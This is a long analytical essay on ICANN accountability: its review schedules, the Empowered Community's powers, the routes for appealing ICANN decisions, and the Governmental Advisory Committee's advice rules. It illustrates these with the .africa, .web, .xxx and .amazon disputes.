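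The plan proposes far fewer compulsory reviews. Domain Incite reported before the Seville meeting that the accountability review would stay on its five-year cycle, but a review of ICANN's structure would take place every 15 years instead of every five. The plan included no regular review of registration data. The Reviews CCG's April *Progress report to GNSO Council* (2026) proposes reviewing security and competition only at the community's request.

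ALAC would therefore keep the review it cares about most, and it still disagrees with the other groups mainly about when the next one should start. The change is greater for the security and registration data reviews, which would become optional. Someone would have to request them and persuade others that they are worth the effort, whereas compulsory reviews take place even when they are inconvenient for ICANN.

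The group published its draft report on 25 June and took comments until 4 August. ICANN (2026) counted 23 submissions, two of them late, and reported on 25 August that the group was considering them as it prepared its final report. The group had hoped to finish by the end of August, according to ICANN At-Large's *At-Large workspace* (2026). The bodies that nominated the group's members must confirm the final report before it goes to the Board. Since the present reviews are in the bylaws, replacing them will require further amendments, which will come before the Empowered Community.

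### Why the groups rarely use these powers

ICANN's participants have never rejected a budget, removed a director through the Empowered Community or recalled the Board. The powers may be working well without being used, because a Board that knows the groups can overrule it has reason to consult them early and drop proposals they dislike.

There is little direct evidence of deterrence. After public comment, ICANN did add reporting requirements to the pause, but it was already changing its proposals in response to comments long before the Empowered Community existed. Showing deterrence would require a case in which directors changed their minds because they expected to lose a vote of the groups, and neither petition produced one.

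The thresholds are high, particularly those that require four groups, but ALAC's 2026 petition failed before it reached the stage at which three groups had to vote for it. No other group supported the petition. Seven days is a short time for volunteers to consult their members, and the ASO answered a day late. But the groups had 21 days in 2025 and gave ALAC no more support then.

The simplest explanation is that the other groups disagreed with ALAC. The ccNSO had asked for the reviews to stop, and its members gave considered reasons for letting the Board stop them. ALAC's claim in its 2026 petition that the groups had dismissed the previous petition "without explanation" is wrong about the ccNSO. The requirement for a second supporter prevents one group from blocking the Board whenever it loses an argument, a power that would be easy to abuse.

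This explanation is less reassuring about accountability in general. The Empowered Community consists of the same organisations that work with the Board every day, and reviews take up their time as well. It gives them a strong remedy if the Board acts against their common interests, but gives outsiders much less protection when the Board and most of the groups agree on something that suits them, such as less frequent scrutiny. ALAC, which exists to speak for users outside the industry, was the only group to object.

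If the review rules had been fundamental bylaws, the Board would have needed three groups to approve the pause, rather than only needing them not to organise against it. Given the ccNSO's position, the Board might well have won that approval, but the groups would have had to vote for the delay and take responsibility for it. They could make the review rules fundamental bylaws when they adopt the new system of reviews.

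The powers that require the support of four groups remain untested. No group petitioned against ICANN's budgets or operating plans in 2026, although they were open to petitions for the same 21-day period. Nobody has needed to recall the Board either, so it is unclear whether four groups could agree to do so in a crisis. Accountability reviewers could ask directors and participants how much these powers influence the Board's decisions, but the last accountability review issued its report in 2020.

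## How ICANN's decisions can be challenged

Companies and people with individual grievances can't invoke the Empowered Community's powers and have to use other routes, which can be slow. The dispute over .web, for example, began with an auction in 2016 and didn't end until July 2026, when Verisign took control of the domain, according to Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign*.

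ICANN's decisions can be challenged through four internal procedures or in court. The most formal internal procedure is the Independent Review Process (IRP), in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its articles of incorporation or bylaws.

| Route | Who can use it | Test | Cost to the complainant | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | Anyone materially affected by what the Board or staff did or failed to do | Did ICANN contradict its mission or policies, overlook material information or rely on false information? | Usually none | The Board changes its decision |
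| Ombuds | Anyone who believes ICANN treated them unfairly | Fairness | None | Mediation or a recommendation |
| Cooperative engagement | Anyone considering an IRP | None | Mainly time | A voluntary agreement |
| IRP | Anyone whom the alleged breach directly harmed | Did ICANN break its articles or bylaws? | Filing fees and lawyers | A binding finding, with recommendations |
| Courts | Anyone with a legal claim who hasn't waived it | Ordinary law | Court fees and lawyers | Damages, an injunction or enforcement of an IRP decision |

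### Reconsideration and the Ombuds

A request for reconsideration must normally reach ICANN within 30 days of the decision. A committee of directors can dismiss it immediately if it is frivolous or doesn't meet the requirements. Otherwise the Ombuds gives an opinion within 15 days, the committee makes a recommendation, and the full Board decides within 135 days of the request. ICANN's bylaws don't require the Board to follow the committee's recommendation, and they exclude disputes over who should run a country-code domain from reconsideration.

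The obvious weakness of reconsideration requests is that the Board judges its own decisions and those of its staff. In May 2024, members of the GNSO Council complained that ICANN's lawyers treated these requests as cases to win. Domain Incite reported that ICANN had dismissed almost all of the dozens it had received. The high dismissal rate doesn't prove the Board is unfair, because requests cost little to file and some are weak. In one recent request, a man complained about missing expiry notices for a domain name. ICANN (2026) explained in papers for a March Board meeting that registrars have to send these notices only to the registered holder, and the man's own documents listed a reseller as the holder.

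The requirement to show harm can also block complaints based on principle. In November 2023 the GNSO's intellectual property constituency challenged a Board decision to limit appeals over grants. The committee dismissed the request because the constituency had not shown how the decision harmed it specifically.

The Ombuds can try to settle a dispute but can't overturn a decision. According to Murphy (2024), the Ombuds for a time stayed out of reconsideration requests about new top-level domains, so the directors judged those requests without an independent opinion. The Ombuds has since asked the Board to replace the office's rules, which date from 2009 (ICANN, 2026).

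### Cooperative engagement and independent review

Before filing an IRP, a complainant can ask ICANN for talks. Under ICANN's *Cooperative Engagement Process* (2013), these are meant to be quick and held without outside lawyers. ICANN names an executive within three business days, and the two sides confer within two more. If that fails, they meet in person within a week. The talks are voluntary, but a claimant who doesn't take part in good faith and then loses the IRP must pay ICANN's legal fees.

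A claimant must file for an Independent Review Process (IRP) within 120 days of learning of the harm and within 12 months of ICANN's action. The claimant and ICANN each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The rules limit each side's opening argument to 25 pages and allow in-person hearings only in extraordinary circumstances. Arbitrators can't hear disputes over country-code delegations, internet numbers or protocol parameters.

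The bylaws set a six-month target for a decision, but major cases have taken much longer. ICANN pays the arbitration's administrative costs, but each side normally pays its own lawyers, and a claimant's bill can reach millions of dollars. A claimant who needs ICANN to wait for the decision before acting can request an emergency arbitrator, for which three applicants for .hotel paid $18,000.

ICANN's bylaws commit it to looking for ways to make the IRP accessible to nonprofit claimants. Money is an obstacle even at the cheaper stages. When the intellectual property constituency asked other GNSO groups to join its reconsideration request, none could afford to.

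### What changed in 2016

Before the IANA transition, IRP arbitrators had a narrower job. They asked whether the Board had avoided conflicts of interest, informed itself properly and used independent judgement. ICANN maintained that their conclusions were only advice.

Under the bylaws of October 2016, arbitrators make their own findings on whether ICANN broke its rules. In claims about directors' fiduciary duties, however, they must respect the directors' reasonable business judgement. Claims can now cover staff and officers as well as the Board, which matters because staff handle most of the work on applications. ICANN also agreed to treat the arbitrators' decisions as binding. If the Board rejects a decision, the claimant can ask a court to enforce it, and under the bylaws the court is meant to accept the arbitrators' findings without rehearing the case.

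A panel's rulings are described as binding, but its powers are limited. The bylaws let a panel declare that ICANN broke a rule and recommend that it suspend a decision, but they don't expressly let a panel award a domain or rewrite a contract. A California court confirmed a ruling in favour of the registrar Namecheap but refused to turn the panel's recommendations into orders, according to BTW Media.

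In 2024 the Board tried to limit these rights. ICANN's community had asked for a bylaw exempting the $220 million Grant Program from reconsideration and the IRP, so that the money wouldn't be spent on litigation with disappointed applicants. The Board proposed a broader text that would have let ICANN exempt other programmes later. Every major group except ALAC objected. Becky Burr, a director, told the GNSO Council that the text was "not going to pass the Empowered Community", and by August ICANN had limited the proposal to the Grant Program.

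Directors gave up a proposal when they expected the groups to defeat it, which is better evidence that the Empowered Community restrains the Board than either of ALAC's petitions. Burr also had a reasonable point about overuse of the IRP. She said that under the present wording, even an engineering firm that lost a bid for an ICANN contract could start one.

### The Standing Panel

The bylaws also provide for a Standing Panel, a pool of at least seven trained arbitrators from which the parties choose three to hear each case. The full panel can hear appeals. The requirement dates from April 2013, before the transition, but critics saw the panel as one of the safeguards ICANN had promised in return for the end of American oversight.

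ICANN didn't begin setting up the panel until 2018. In 2022 a group of volunteers started choosing candidates from applications with the names removed. The Board approved 12 people in January 2024, and ICANN published their names that September, more than eleven years after the bylaws first required a panel. Most are lawyers or law professors with long experience of arbitration. One is African and the rest are North American or European, although the bylaws call for reasonable efforts towards regional diversity.

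Meanwhile, claimants had no panel to appeal to. In October 2020, the three .hotel applicants sued ICANN over the delay, claiming that it had saved $2.7 million in fees by not appointing anyone. The emergency arbitrator in their IRP had already declined to order an immediate appointment.

The panel now exists, and ICDR, the arbitration body that administers IRPs, expects parties to choose from it. There is little evidence yet on whether it makes cases faster or their outcomes more consistent. Two of the best-known recent cases, Namecheap's second IRP and the second one over .web, ended when the claimants withdrew. The rules are also unfinished. ICDR publishes ICANN's *Interim Supplementary Procedures* (2018), and in July 2024 ICANN was still consulting on changes to how deadlines for filing are set and arbitrators are chosen.

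### Suing ICANN

Applicants for new top-level domains in 2012 had to agree not to sue ICANN over their applications, though they could still use its internal procedures. The waiver had a practical purpose, since lawsuits by losing applicants could have delayed the whole round. But it also makes the quality of the IRP more important, because an applicant may have no other recourse.

Murphy notes that courts have disagreed about whether the waiver is fully enforceable. In 2016 a federal judge in the .africa dispute found serious questions about its validity, while another dismissed a lawsuit over .web because the applicant had signed the waiver.

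### The .africa case

DotConnectAfrica, founded by Sophia Bekele, applied in 2012 to run the .africa top-level domain. Its rival, ZA Central Registry of South Africa, had the African Union's support. In 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) advised ICANN that DotConnectAfrica's application should not proceed, and the Board accepted the advice. DotConnectAfrica filed a request for review under the Independent Review Process (IRP) that October.

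The panel ruled on 9 July 2015 that the Board had broken ICANN's articles and bylaws. The Board had accepted the governments' advice without properly examining whether the governments had treated the application fairly. A week later, the Board told staff to resume evaluating the application as quickly as possible, according to Domain Mondo (2015).

The ruling gave DotConnectAfrica another chance, but like any applicant for the name of a continent, it still needed the support of at least 60% of the region's governments. In 2016 ICANN's evaluators concluded that DotConnectAfrica had not shown it had this support, and the Board proceeded with ZA Central Registry. The .africa domain entered the root in February 2017.

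DotConnectAfrica sued ICANN in January 2016 instead of filing another IRP. According to Bekele's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published by CircleID, the court stopped the case under judicial estoppel, which prevents a party that has succeeded with one position from later taking the opposite one. DotConnectAfrica had helped persuade the arbitrators to treat their ruling as binding by telling them that the waiver left it with no other forum, so it could not then ask a court to hear the dispute.

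That result is consistent, but it is harsh because ICANN wrote the waiver and DotConnectAfrica merely described its terms. Bekele also says documents from the lawsuit revealed misconduct by ICANN's staff. She has an obvious interest in the case, and no trial tested the allegation. The old IRP was also poorly suited to testing it, because it concentrated on the Board's conduct.

### The .web case

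Seven companies applied for .web in 2012, including Afilias and a small company, Nu Dot Co. Verisign did not apply, but in 2015 it secretly agreed to finance Nu Dot Co's bid in exchange for the domain. Nu Dot Co won ICANN's auction in July 2016 for $135 million, the amount Afilias had bid, according to Domain Name Wire (2026). In a private auction, the losing applicants would have shared the proceeds and might have received tens of millions of dollars each, so they had a financial reason to be angry as well as a complaint about secrecy.

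A press release from Afilias (2021), which quotes the panel at length, describes what followed. Afilias asked ICANN to investigate. ICANN's lawyers obtained the secret agreement from Verisign but didn't tell Afilias they had it. In September 2016 ICANN twice promised in writing to evaluate the complaint, but in November the Board decided to defer the question. Afilias didn't learn of that decision until June 2020. In 2018 ICANN's staff started to complete a registry agreement with Nu Dot Co, as though the complaint had been rejected.

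Afilias filed an IRP in November 2018, and the panel issued its decision on 20 May 2021. It found that ICANN had failed to act openly and to apply its policies fairly, and it named Afilias the prevailing party on liability for its core claims. Domain Name Wire is therefore wrong to say that Afilias lost. But according to ICANNWiki, the panel refused to disqualify Nu Dot Co's bid or give Afilias the right to .web. It returned the matter to the Board and noted that another panel could review the Board's decision.

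Afilias's applicant company, by then called Altanovo Domains, asked the panel to revisit its decision. The rules allow a panel to clarify a ruling or deal with a claim it overlooked, but not to reconsider the whole case. The panel penalised the company for seeking a full reconsideration, as reported in CircleID's *IRP Panel Sanctions Afilias, Clears the Way for ICANN to Decide .web* (2021).

The Board took until 30 April 2023 to decide that Nu Dot Co had broken no rules. Altanovo began cooperative engagement talks three days later and filed a second IRP on 14 July. Altanovo (2023) accused ICANN of a biased investigation, and ICANN (2023) replied that it had treated the company equally. The first panel had expressly left the Board's decision open to review, so an essay sympathetic to Verisign (CircleID, 2023) went too far when it called the prospect of another IRP "delay for delay's sake"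 and an abuse of process. Still, each new filing kept .web off the market, which gave Altanovo leverage however strong its case was.

Altanovo withdrew in July 2026, before the second panel ruled. On 22 July, Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root after the parties settled all their disputes on confidential terms. Domain Incite and Domain Name Wire suspect that Verisign paid Altanovo to drop its claims. This is plausible, but neither Verisign nor Altanovo has confirmed it. *Lancement Du .web* (Sheryl, 2026) gives 10 December 2026 as the date when trademark owners could start registering names.

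### What winners have obtained

By September 2024 claimants had filed more than 20 IRPs in 16 years, and ICANN's win-loss record was "not great", according to Murphy. The table covers eight prominent cases but leaves out those ICANN won, such as Booking.com's case over .hotels in 2015, so it can't show how often claimants succeed.

| Case | Outcome of the IRP | What the claimant obtained |
|---|---|---|
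| .xxx | Won, 2010 | The domain, in 2011 |
| .africa | Won, 2015 | A new evaluation, but not the domain |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | Won, 2016 | $235,000 in fees, but none of the domains |
| .amazon | Won, 2017 | The domain, after further years of dispute |
| .web, first IRP | Won on liability, 2021 | A new Board decision, but not the domain |
| Namecheap, first IRP | Largely won, 2022 | A new review, but not the price caps it wanted |
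| Namecheap, second IRP | Withdrawn, 2025 | Nothing |
| .web, second IRP | Withdrawn, 2026 | A confidential settlement |

Of the six claimants that won a ruling, two eventually got what they were seeking. In *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* (CircleID), Bekele uses several of these cases to argue that ICANN offers many procedures but no reliable remedy. When DotConnectAfrica went to court, she writes, ICANN argued that DotConnectAfrica should have filed another IRP. Altanovo did file another and still didn't get .web, but it withdrew before the panel could decide, perhaps in return for money, which weakens the comparison.

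According to Bekele, ICANN argued in the second .web case that the panel had no authority to order the steps that would give Altanovo the domain. There is a good argument for that limit, because a panel can find that ICANN handled an application unfairly without knowing whether the applicant deserved to win. DotConnectAfrica still needed the support of African governments, and Nu Dot Co might have kept .web after a fair investigation. Three arbitrators chosen for one dispute are also poorly placed to decide who should run part of the root, especially when the rival applicant isn't a full party. Verisign and Nu Dot Co took part in the first .web case only as outside parties allowed to make arguments.

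Like an IRP panel, a court often sends a government agency's flawed decision back to the agency instead of making a new one. But a court can usually order the agency to act and punish it for refusing, while an IRP panel depends on the Board or a later lawsuit to put its ruling into effect. The new decision also comes from the body that broke the rules, and in the .web case the Board took almost two years to make it.

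Bekele is therefore right that the remedy is weak, though proving a breach does not necessarily entitle a claimant to a domain. ICANN could strengthen the remedy without giving arbitrators control of the root zone. It could let panels set a deadline for the new decision and require independent evaluators to make it. It could also pay a successful claimant's legal costs. Under the present bylaws, a panel can make ICANN pay them only if its defence was frivolous or abusive, so a company can spend millions of dollars proving a breach and recover none of it.

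## How governments advise ICANN

Governments take part in ICANN mainly through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). They have no vote on the Board or the GNSO Council, but the Board must follow a more demanding procedure to reject GAC advice than to reject advice from any other advisory committee. In the .africa case, arbitrators faulted the Board for accepting GAC advice without examining it.

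### Members and meetings

Any national government can join the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which has 184 member governments and 41 observers. The observers, many of them intergovernmental organisations, can speak but not vote. Under the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025), each member's representative must hold elected office or have a government job that mainly involves making or influencing policy. The committee elects a chair and five vice-chairs, and each year it appoints its non-voting liaison to the Board.

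The GAC adopts a text by consensus if no member formally objects. A third of the members make a quorum, and a decision stands even if some members are absent. Consensus advice therefore shows only that no government present formally objected, not that all 184 members agreed. If members can't agree, the chair reports the full range of their views to the Board.

### From communiqué to scorecard

The GAC puts its advice in a communiqué, which it normally writes during an ICANN public meeting. At the March 2026 meeting in Mumbai, it held six drafting sessions. In the fifth, Nicolas Caballero read out a paragraph about a future meeting of senior officials while the group waited for text on registration data (ICANN, *GAC Communique Drafting (5 of 6)*, 2026).

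Much of a communiqué consists of comments on "issues of importance", reminders about earlier advice and reports of discussions, rather than new advice. The Board answers many of these comments in writing, as ICANN did after Mumbai, but the special bylaw duties apply only to advice. The Board responds to advice in a "scorecard", a table that sets its answer beside each item.

In 2024, for example, ICANN was preparing a programme to help applicants who couldn't otherwise afford a new top-level domain. The GAC objected to the plan to assess requests for help in order of arrival, and wanted people from ICANN's community with relevant expertise to take part in the assessment. Its consensus advice from the Kigali meeting, issued on 17 June 2024, covered both points.

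The GNSO Council sent the Board its views on 12 July, and the Board discussed the advice with the GAC three days later. On 29 July the Board published a scorecard and opened formal consultations. ICANN (2024) explained that the Board valued the community's expertise but thought that using outside volunteers as evaluators would increase the risk of conflicts of interest and legal challenges. The Board and the GAC met on 16 September and confirmed their understanding by letter in October. On 24 October, a little over four months after the exchange began, the Board accepted a compromise on one item and rejected the other, according to ICANN's record of the resolutions.

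### The 60% rule

Section 12.2 of ICANN's bylaws sets out the Board's duties:

- The Board must "duly" take the GAC's advice on public policy into account, both when it forms policies and when it adopts them.
- If it decides to act inconsistently with any GAC advice, it must tell the committee and give its reasons.
- It can reject consensus advice only by a vote of at least 60% of the Board.
- It must then negotiate with the GAC, promptly and in good faith, and look for an outcome that both can accept.
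- If they find none, the Board can go ahead, but must explain in its final decision why it didn't follow the advice.

The bylaws list the vote before the negotiation, but in the Kigali case the Board gave notice that it might refuse, negotiated, and then voted on the rejection.

With all 16 voting directors present, 60% is 9.6, so rejection takes ten votes, one more than an ordinary majority. Under the bylaws, the percentage is based on the directors at the meeting unless a rule refers to "all Directors". This rule doesn't, so the number of votes needed falls when fewer directors attend.

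| Directors present | Ordinary majority | 60% | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 14 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

At its October 2024 meeting, the Board postponed approving a fundamental bylaw change because too few directors were present, but it was still able to reject the GAC's advice. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against rejection, because the director is present but doesn't add to the 60% needed to reject the advice.

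### The two-thirds proposal of 2014

Before 2016, a simple majority of the Board could refuse GAC advice (CircleID, *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment*, 2014), although the Board already had to give reasons and seek a solution. The rules for the 2012 application round went a little further, and a GAC consensus objection created a "strong presumption" against an application. *Bringing a Responsible Closure to the gTLD Implement Process* (CircleID, 2011), an essay about those rules, suggested requiring a 66% Board vote to refuse consensus advice.

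ICANN's *Proposed Bylaws Amendments* (2014), released for comment that August, would have required two-thirds of the directors eligible to vote to support any final decision not to follow advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). A joint working group of the Board and the GAC had recommended this threshold, and ICANN's second accountability review had repeated the recommendation. The text covered all GAC advice, including advice that some governments opposed.

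Robin Gross, a former chair of ICANN's noncommercial group, called this a "governmental veto" in CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN*. She feared that governments, many of them undemocratic, would overturn policies that volunteers had spent years negotiating. She also claimed, mistakenly, that directors' conflicts of interest would push the real threshold far above two-thirds. The proposal left conflicted directors out of the count, so if four of 16 stood aside, eight votes would have been enough.

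The Daily Signal also objected, and reported that the Board was already following a two-thirds rule informally. Its claim that governments had no privileged position was wrong, because theirs was the only advisory committee the Board had a duty to negotiate with.

Supporters could answer that the Board already needed two-thirds to reject some policy recommendations from the GNSO and the ccNSO. The comparison is only partly fair, because those bodies must first take a proposal through a long public process. Gross's best argument was that nothing prevented the GAC from adopting majority voting and then imposing the majority's wishes through the Board. ICANN never adopted the amendment, but the people negotiating the end of American oversight soon faced the same problem.

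### Stress Test 18

The working group on accountability tested its plans against hypothetical crises. In the eighteenth, the GAC gave up consensus and began to adopt advice by majority vote. The Board would then have had to seek a solution with the GAC even when many governments opposed the advice, and might have ended up arbitrating between states.

Some governments had said they wanted to move away from consensus, and the change would have been easy to make. The GAC can amend its operating principles by a simple majority of the members physically present, in two votes at separate meetings at least 60 days apart. At the GAC's current size, a quorum is 62 governments, so as few as 32 could amend the principles.

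The working group, CCWG-Accountability, proposed to keep the duty to negotiate only for consensus advice. Its late-2015 draft, *Recommendation #12*, contained no special voting threshold. The group argued that the Board should negotiate differences between ICANN and governments but not differences among governments. NTIA regarded the issue as a direct test of its condition that the transition not significantly expand governments' role.

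Several governments objected to the proposed definition of consensus. At its Dublin meeting in October 2015, the GAC said that each advisory committee should remain free to define consensus for itself, and it pointed again to the two-thirds threshold. Some participants complained that the proposed definition was too inflexible because one government could deprive the rest of the benefit of the rule. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016) records the alternatives the group considered.

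| Proposal | Advice with special status | Vote needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Consensus, as the GAC chose to define it | More than two-thirds |
| Denmark and other European governments | No formal objection | Two-thirds |
| The same proposal, second category | Objections from only a very small minority | Majority |
| Compromise of 24 November 2015 | Broad support without significant objection | Majority |
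| Final text, February 2016 | No formal objection | 60% |

The final threshold was a concession to governments in return for a strict definition of consensus. Opponents of a two-thirds threshold got it reduced to 60%, which means the Board needs one fewer vote at a full meeting. The group also made clear that government advice could not excuse a breach of ICANN's bylaws, and that anyone harmed by a breach could still bring an IRP case.

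Some opponents of the compromise thought it too restrictive and discriminatory towards the GAC. Others thought the GAC should have to choose between the privileged status of its advice and a vote in the Empowered Community.

The complaint about a lone objector had some force, but the working group let the GAC set rules on how members raise objections. The GAC could, for example, disallow an objection that no other country will join. In March 2017 members discussed several grades of advice, including a category with up to three objections, according to Digital Watch's *GAC discussions on issues related to ICANN accountability and new ICANN bylaws* (2017). Several members preferred to keep adopting advice only by consensus. The 2025 principles still define consensus as the absence of any formal objection, the definition that some governments resented having written into ICANN's bylaws.

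### The carve-out

The other part of the bargain limits the GAC's vote in the Empowered Community. Without this limit, governments could persuade the Board to do something and then help defeat a challenge to it.

The "GAC carve-out" applies when the Board adopts a resolution consistent with GAC consensus advice and states that the advice was a material factor. If other groups challenge how the Board carried out that advice, the GAC may give its opinion, but its support or objection does not count. Decisions that normally need support from four groups then need support from three, with no more than one objecting.

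Excluding the GAC from a vote helps challengers more than its abstention would. If the GAC abstains, all four other groups must agree to reject a budget, but under the carve-out three are enough. This difference could matter because in 2017 the GAC planned to abstain from final Empowered Community votes whenever its members lacked consensus.

The carve-out covers an attempt to recall the Board only if an IRP panel has already found that the Board broke ICANN's articles or bylaws in carrying out the advice. The Board also decides whether the advice was a material factor in its own challenged decision, and so whether the carve-out applies.

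The governments that called this discriminatory had a reasonable case. When a bylaw change comes from the GNSO's own policy work, the GNSO has a decisive say over any challenge to it, while the GAC loses its vote when its own advice is at issue. The best defence is that GNSO policy has been through public comment and a vote among competing interests, whereas governments can adopt advice in a few days.

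### How the Board approved .xxx

The main example of the Board openly refusing GAC advice predates the 60% rule. ICM Registry applied to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. The Board rejected the application in 2007, lost the first major IRP case over that decision, and returned to the proposed contract in 2010. BTW Media's *GAC Advice and the Governmental Veto That Is Not Called One* describes what followed.

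In December 2010 the Board concluded that signing the contract would conflict with three items of GAC advice. It explained its position, met the GAC in Brussels, and continued the talks in San Francisco. Some governments neither endorsed nor opposed the domain, while others strongly opposed it and warned that governments might block access to it.

On 18 March 2011 the Board declared that the talks had failed and approved the contract, with nine directors in favour, three against and four abstaining. Nine of 16 is 56%, so the same result would be one vote short today if the GAC's advice counted as consensus advice. It might not have counted, because governments were divided. The decision showed that the Board could proceed without the GAC's agreement, and the domain entered the root that year.

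### Rejections since 2016

The Board has formally rejected consensus advice at least twice under the new rule, on the Kigali item in October 2024 and on auctions in January 2025. Neither case ended in the kind of deadlock the two sides reached over .xxx.

In June 2023, the GAC advised the Board on auctions between applicants who want the same name. It asked the Board to avoid ICANN's auctions of last resort when commercial and noncommercial applicants compete, and suggested drawing lots as a possible alternative. It also wanted ICANN to ban or strongly discourage private auctions, in which losing applicants share the money the winner pays.

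Governments largely got what they wanted on private auctions. Murphy (2024) reported in *Private auctions could be banned in new gTLD next round* that the Board was "sympathetic" and had hired a consultant to help make such auctions less attractive. In Kigali, the GAC (2024) hardened its position by calling for a complete ban. The rules for the 2026 round forbid private settlements of this kind.

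The Board resisted the rest of the GAC's advice. On 8 June 2024 it gave notice that it might not follow the advice on last-resort auctions. It doubted that ICANN could reliably sort applicants by their business plans, thought that drawing lots might create legal problems, and pointed out that the GNSO's policy kept the auctions. The GAC asked for a discussion across the whole community before any decision. In September, directors spent part of a workshop on the alternatives, including sealed bids and a raffle, according to ICANN (2024).

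The two sides eventually agreed that applicants could name a replacement string, a second-choice name to use if others wanted the first. On 26 January 2025 the Board rejected the advice "as originally presented" and adopted this solution. The change lets a poorer applicant avoid a bidding war, but it doesn't improve its chance of winning its first choice.

### Advice and early warnings in the 2026 round

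Governments have also tried to influence when the new domains can open. In June 2025 the GAC drafted advice that policy work on bulk registrations should start before ICANN's meeting that October. Murphy (2025) reported in *Governments erect bulk-reg barrier to new gTLD next round* that governments wanted the resulting rules in place before new domains entered the root. The GNSO Council asked for an issue report two months after the GAC drafted its advice. A Council team was already studying DNS abuse, so the advice may have sped up the work rather than prompted it.

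A government that dislikes an application can issue an early warning without the GAC's consensus. The warning doesn't stop the application, but it alerts the applicant that an objection or GAC advice may follow, while there is still time to withdraw or change the plan. GNSO policy for the round requires the government to explain its concern and how the applicant might address it, and calls for warnings to be issued during the public comment period. That period opened only on 17 November 2026, so it is too early to judge how governments will use the warnings.

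The GAC can go further and advise the Board to refuse an application. If no government formally objects to that advice, the Board needs a 60% vote to reject it. The GNSO recommended leaving the old "strong presumption" in favour of such advice out of the new round's rules because it has no basis in the bylaws, and the 2016 compromise expressly created no such presumption. Directors therefore have to judge the reasons for the advice themselves, a duty that was also at issue in the long dispute over .amazon.

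### Whether "advisory" is the right word

The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) has a legally advisory role. Under its own principles, it isn't a decision-making body and has no legal authority to act for ICANN. Ten ICANN directors can reject its consensus advice, and they can proceed even if negotiations with the GAC fail.

BTW Media prefers the term "veto pressure", arguing that directors may narrow or abandon a proposal early because they doubt they can get 60% of the votes. This could happen, but at a full meeting the rule requires only one vote more than a majority, so it should matter only when the Board is almost evenly divided.

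Delay is probably the greater burden. Refusing part of the Kigali advice took four months, and the dispute over last-resort auctions lasted 19 months. Such delays are a serious problem when ICANN is trying to open an application round on schedule, and they give the Board a reason to offer governments concessions. Governments can also regulate registries and registrars at home, whatever the Board decides.

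ALAC has much less leverage than the GAC. The Board must give reasons when it responds to ALAC's formal advice, but it needs no special majority to reject that advice and has no duty to negotiate. Although the GAC is also an advisory committee, it can require the Board to negotiate.

It is harder to establish how much governments gain from this right. The number of rejections is a poor guide, since the Board may accept advice either because it is persuaded or to avoid a dispute. BTW Media sensibly suggests that independent reviewers examine accepted advice as well as refusals. The GAC has been surveying its participants on their influence over ICANN policy, but by June 2026 only about 20 had replied, according to a speaker in ICANN's *GAC Leadership and Operations Update* (2026), who hoped for around 50.

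## The dispute over .amazon

In 2014 ICANN's Board refused to let Amazon, the online retailer, run .amazon because the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) had advised against it. Arbitrators ruled in 2017 that the Board had in effect given governments a veto. In 2019 the Board approved the domain over the objections of eight South American countries. The domain entered the root in June 2020, eight years after Amazon applied.

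### Two claims to one name

Amazon applied in April 2012 for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents to protect its brand and develop new services for its customers. According to *Amazon's Prehearing Brief*, written by the company's lawyers Thorne and Rapawy (2017), Amazon had by March 2016 registered its trademarks in more than 170 countries, including Brazil and Peru.

For the 2012 round, ICANN banned applications for country names and required government support for the names of certain cities, provinces and other regions. It relied mainly on lists from the International Organization for Standardization. The Amazon region spans several countries and isn't an administrative unit of any of them, so "Amazon" wasn't on any of the lists.

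Brazil and Peru issued an early warning on 20 November 2012, which Bolivia, Ecuador and Guyana endorsed. They argued that giving a company exclusive rights would prevent others from using the domain to protect the Amazon, raise awareness of it, or bring together websites about the people who live there. They added that the governments of the region hadn't supported the application, and that the word was part of the English name of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization (ACTO). ACTO's eight members are Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Guyana, Peru, Suriname and Venezuela.

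ACTO's members later made a broader claim, which the Board quoted in ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019). They said that the name, in any language, was part of their cultural heritage and identity, and that, unless they agreed otherwise, the domain should serve only the interests of the region's peoples.

Each side had a reasonable case. Amazon had followed the published rules, which didn't require government support for an unlisted name but did let governments object to names that raised "sensitivities". However, the lists protected places by administrative status rather than importance. Amazon's control of .amazon would also exclude others in a way that its trademarks never had, because a top-level domain has only one operator, while a trademark doesn't stop people from using the same word for a river.

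### How the directors came to refuse

Amazon tried early to settle the dispute, offering on 4 July 2013 not to oppose future domains such as .amazonia and to reserve names within .amazon that would send users to official government websites. Brazil and Peru weren't satisfied.

On 13 July ICANN's evaluators gave the .amazon application 41 points out of 41 and confirmed that it wasn't a protected geographic name. Amazon cited the perfect score in a 2017 letter to the Board, which CircleID (2017) published. But the points measured technical, operational and financial competence, not who had the better claim to the name.

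Three days later the GAC discussed the applications in Durban. *Final Declaration* (2017), by Bonner, O'Brien and Matz, the arbitrators who later heard the case, gives the fullest account of the meeting. Brazil and Peru led the opposition, and about 18 delegations supported them. Peru's representative wrongly told the meeting that "Amazon" was on ICANN's list of geographic names, and nobody corrected him. The chair, Heather Dryden, had turned down Amazon's request to circulate written material. She asked whether any member objected to consensus advice against the applications, and none did. The GAC advised the Board to refuse them and gave no reasons.

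The United States could have prevented consensus by objecting. Domain Incite's *Governments slammed for overreach as Amazon wins gTLD appeal* reports that the United States withdrew an earlier objection for political reasons connected to the "then-recent announcement" of the IANA transition. The announcement can't have been the reason, because NTIA made it in March 2014, eight months after the Durban meeting. The United States may still have had a political motive. Snowden's disclosures had begun a month before Durban, and an objection would have set the United States against several South American governments on behalf of an American company. This explanation fits the dates, but it is only an inference.

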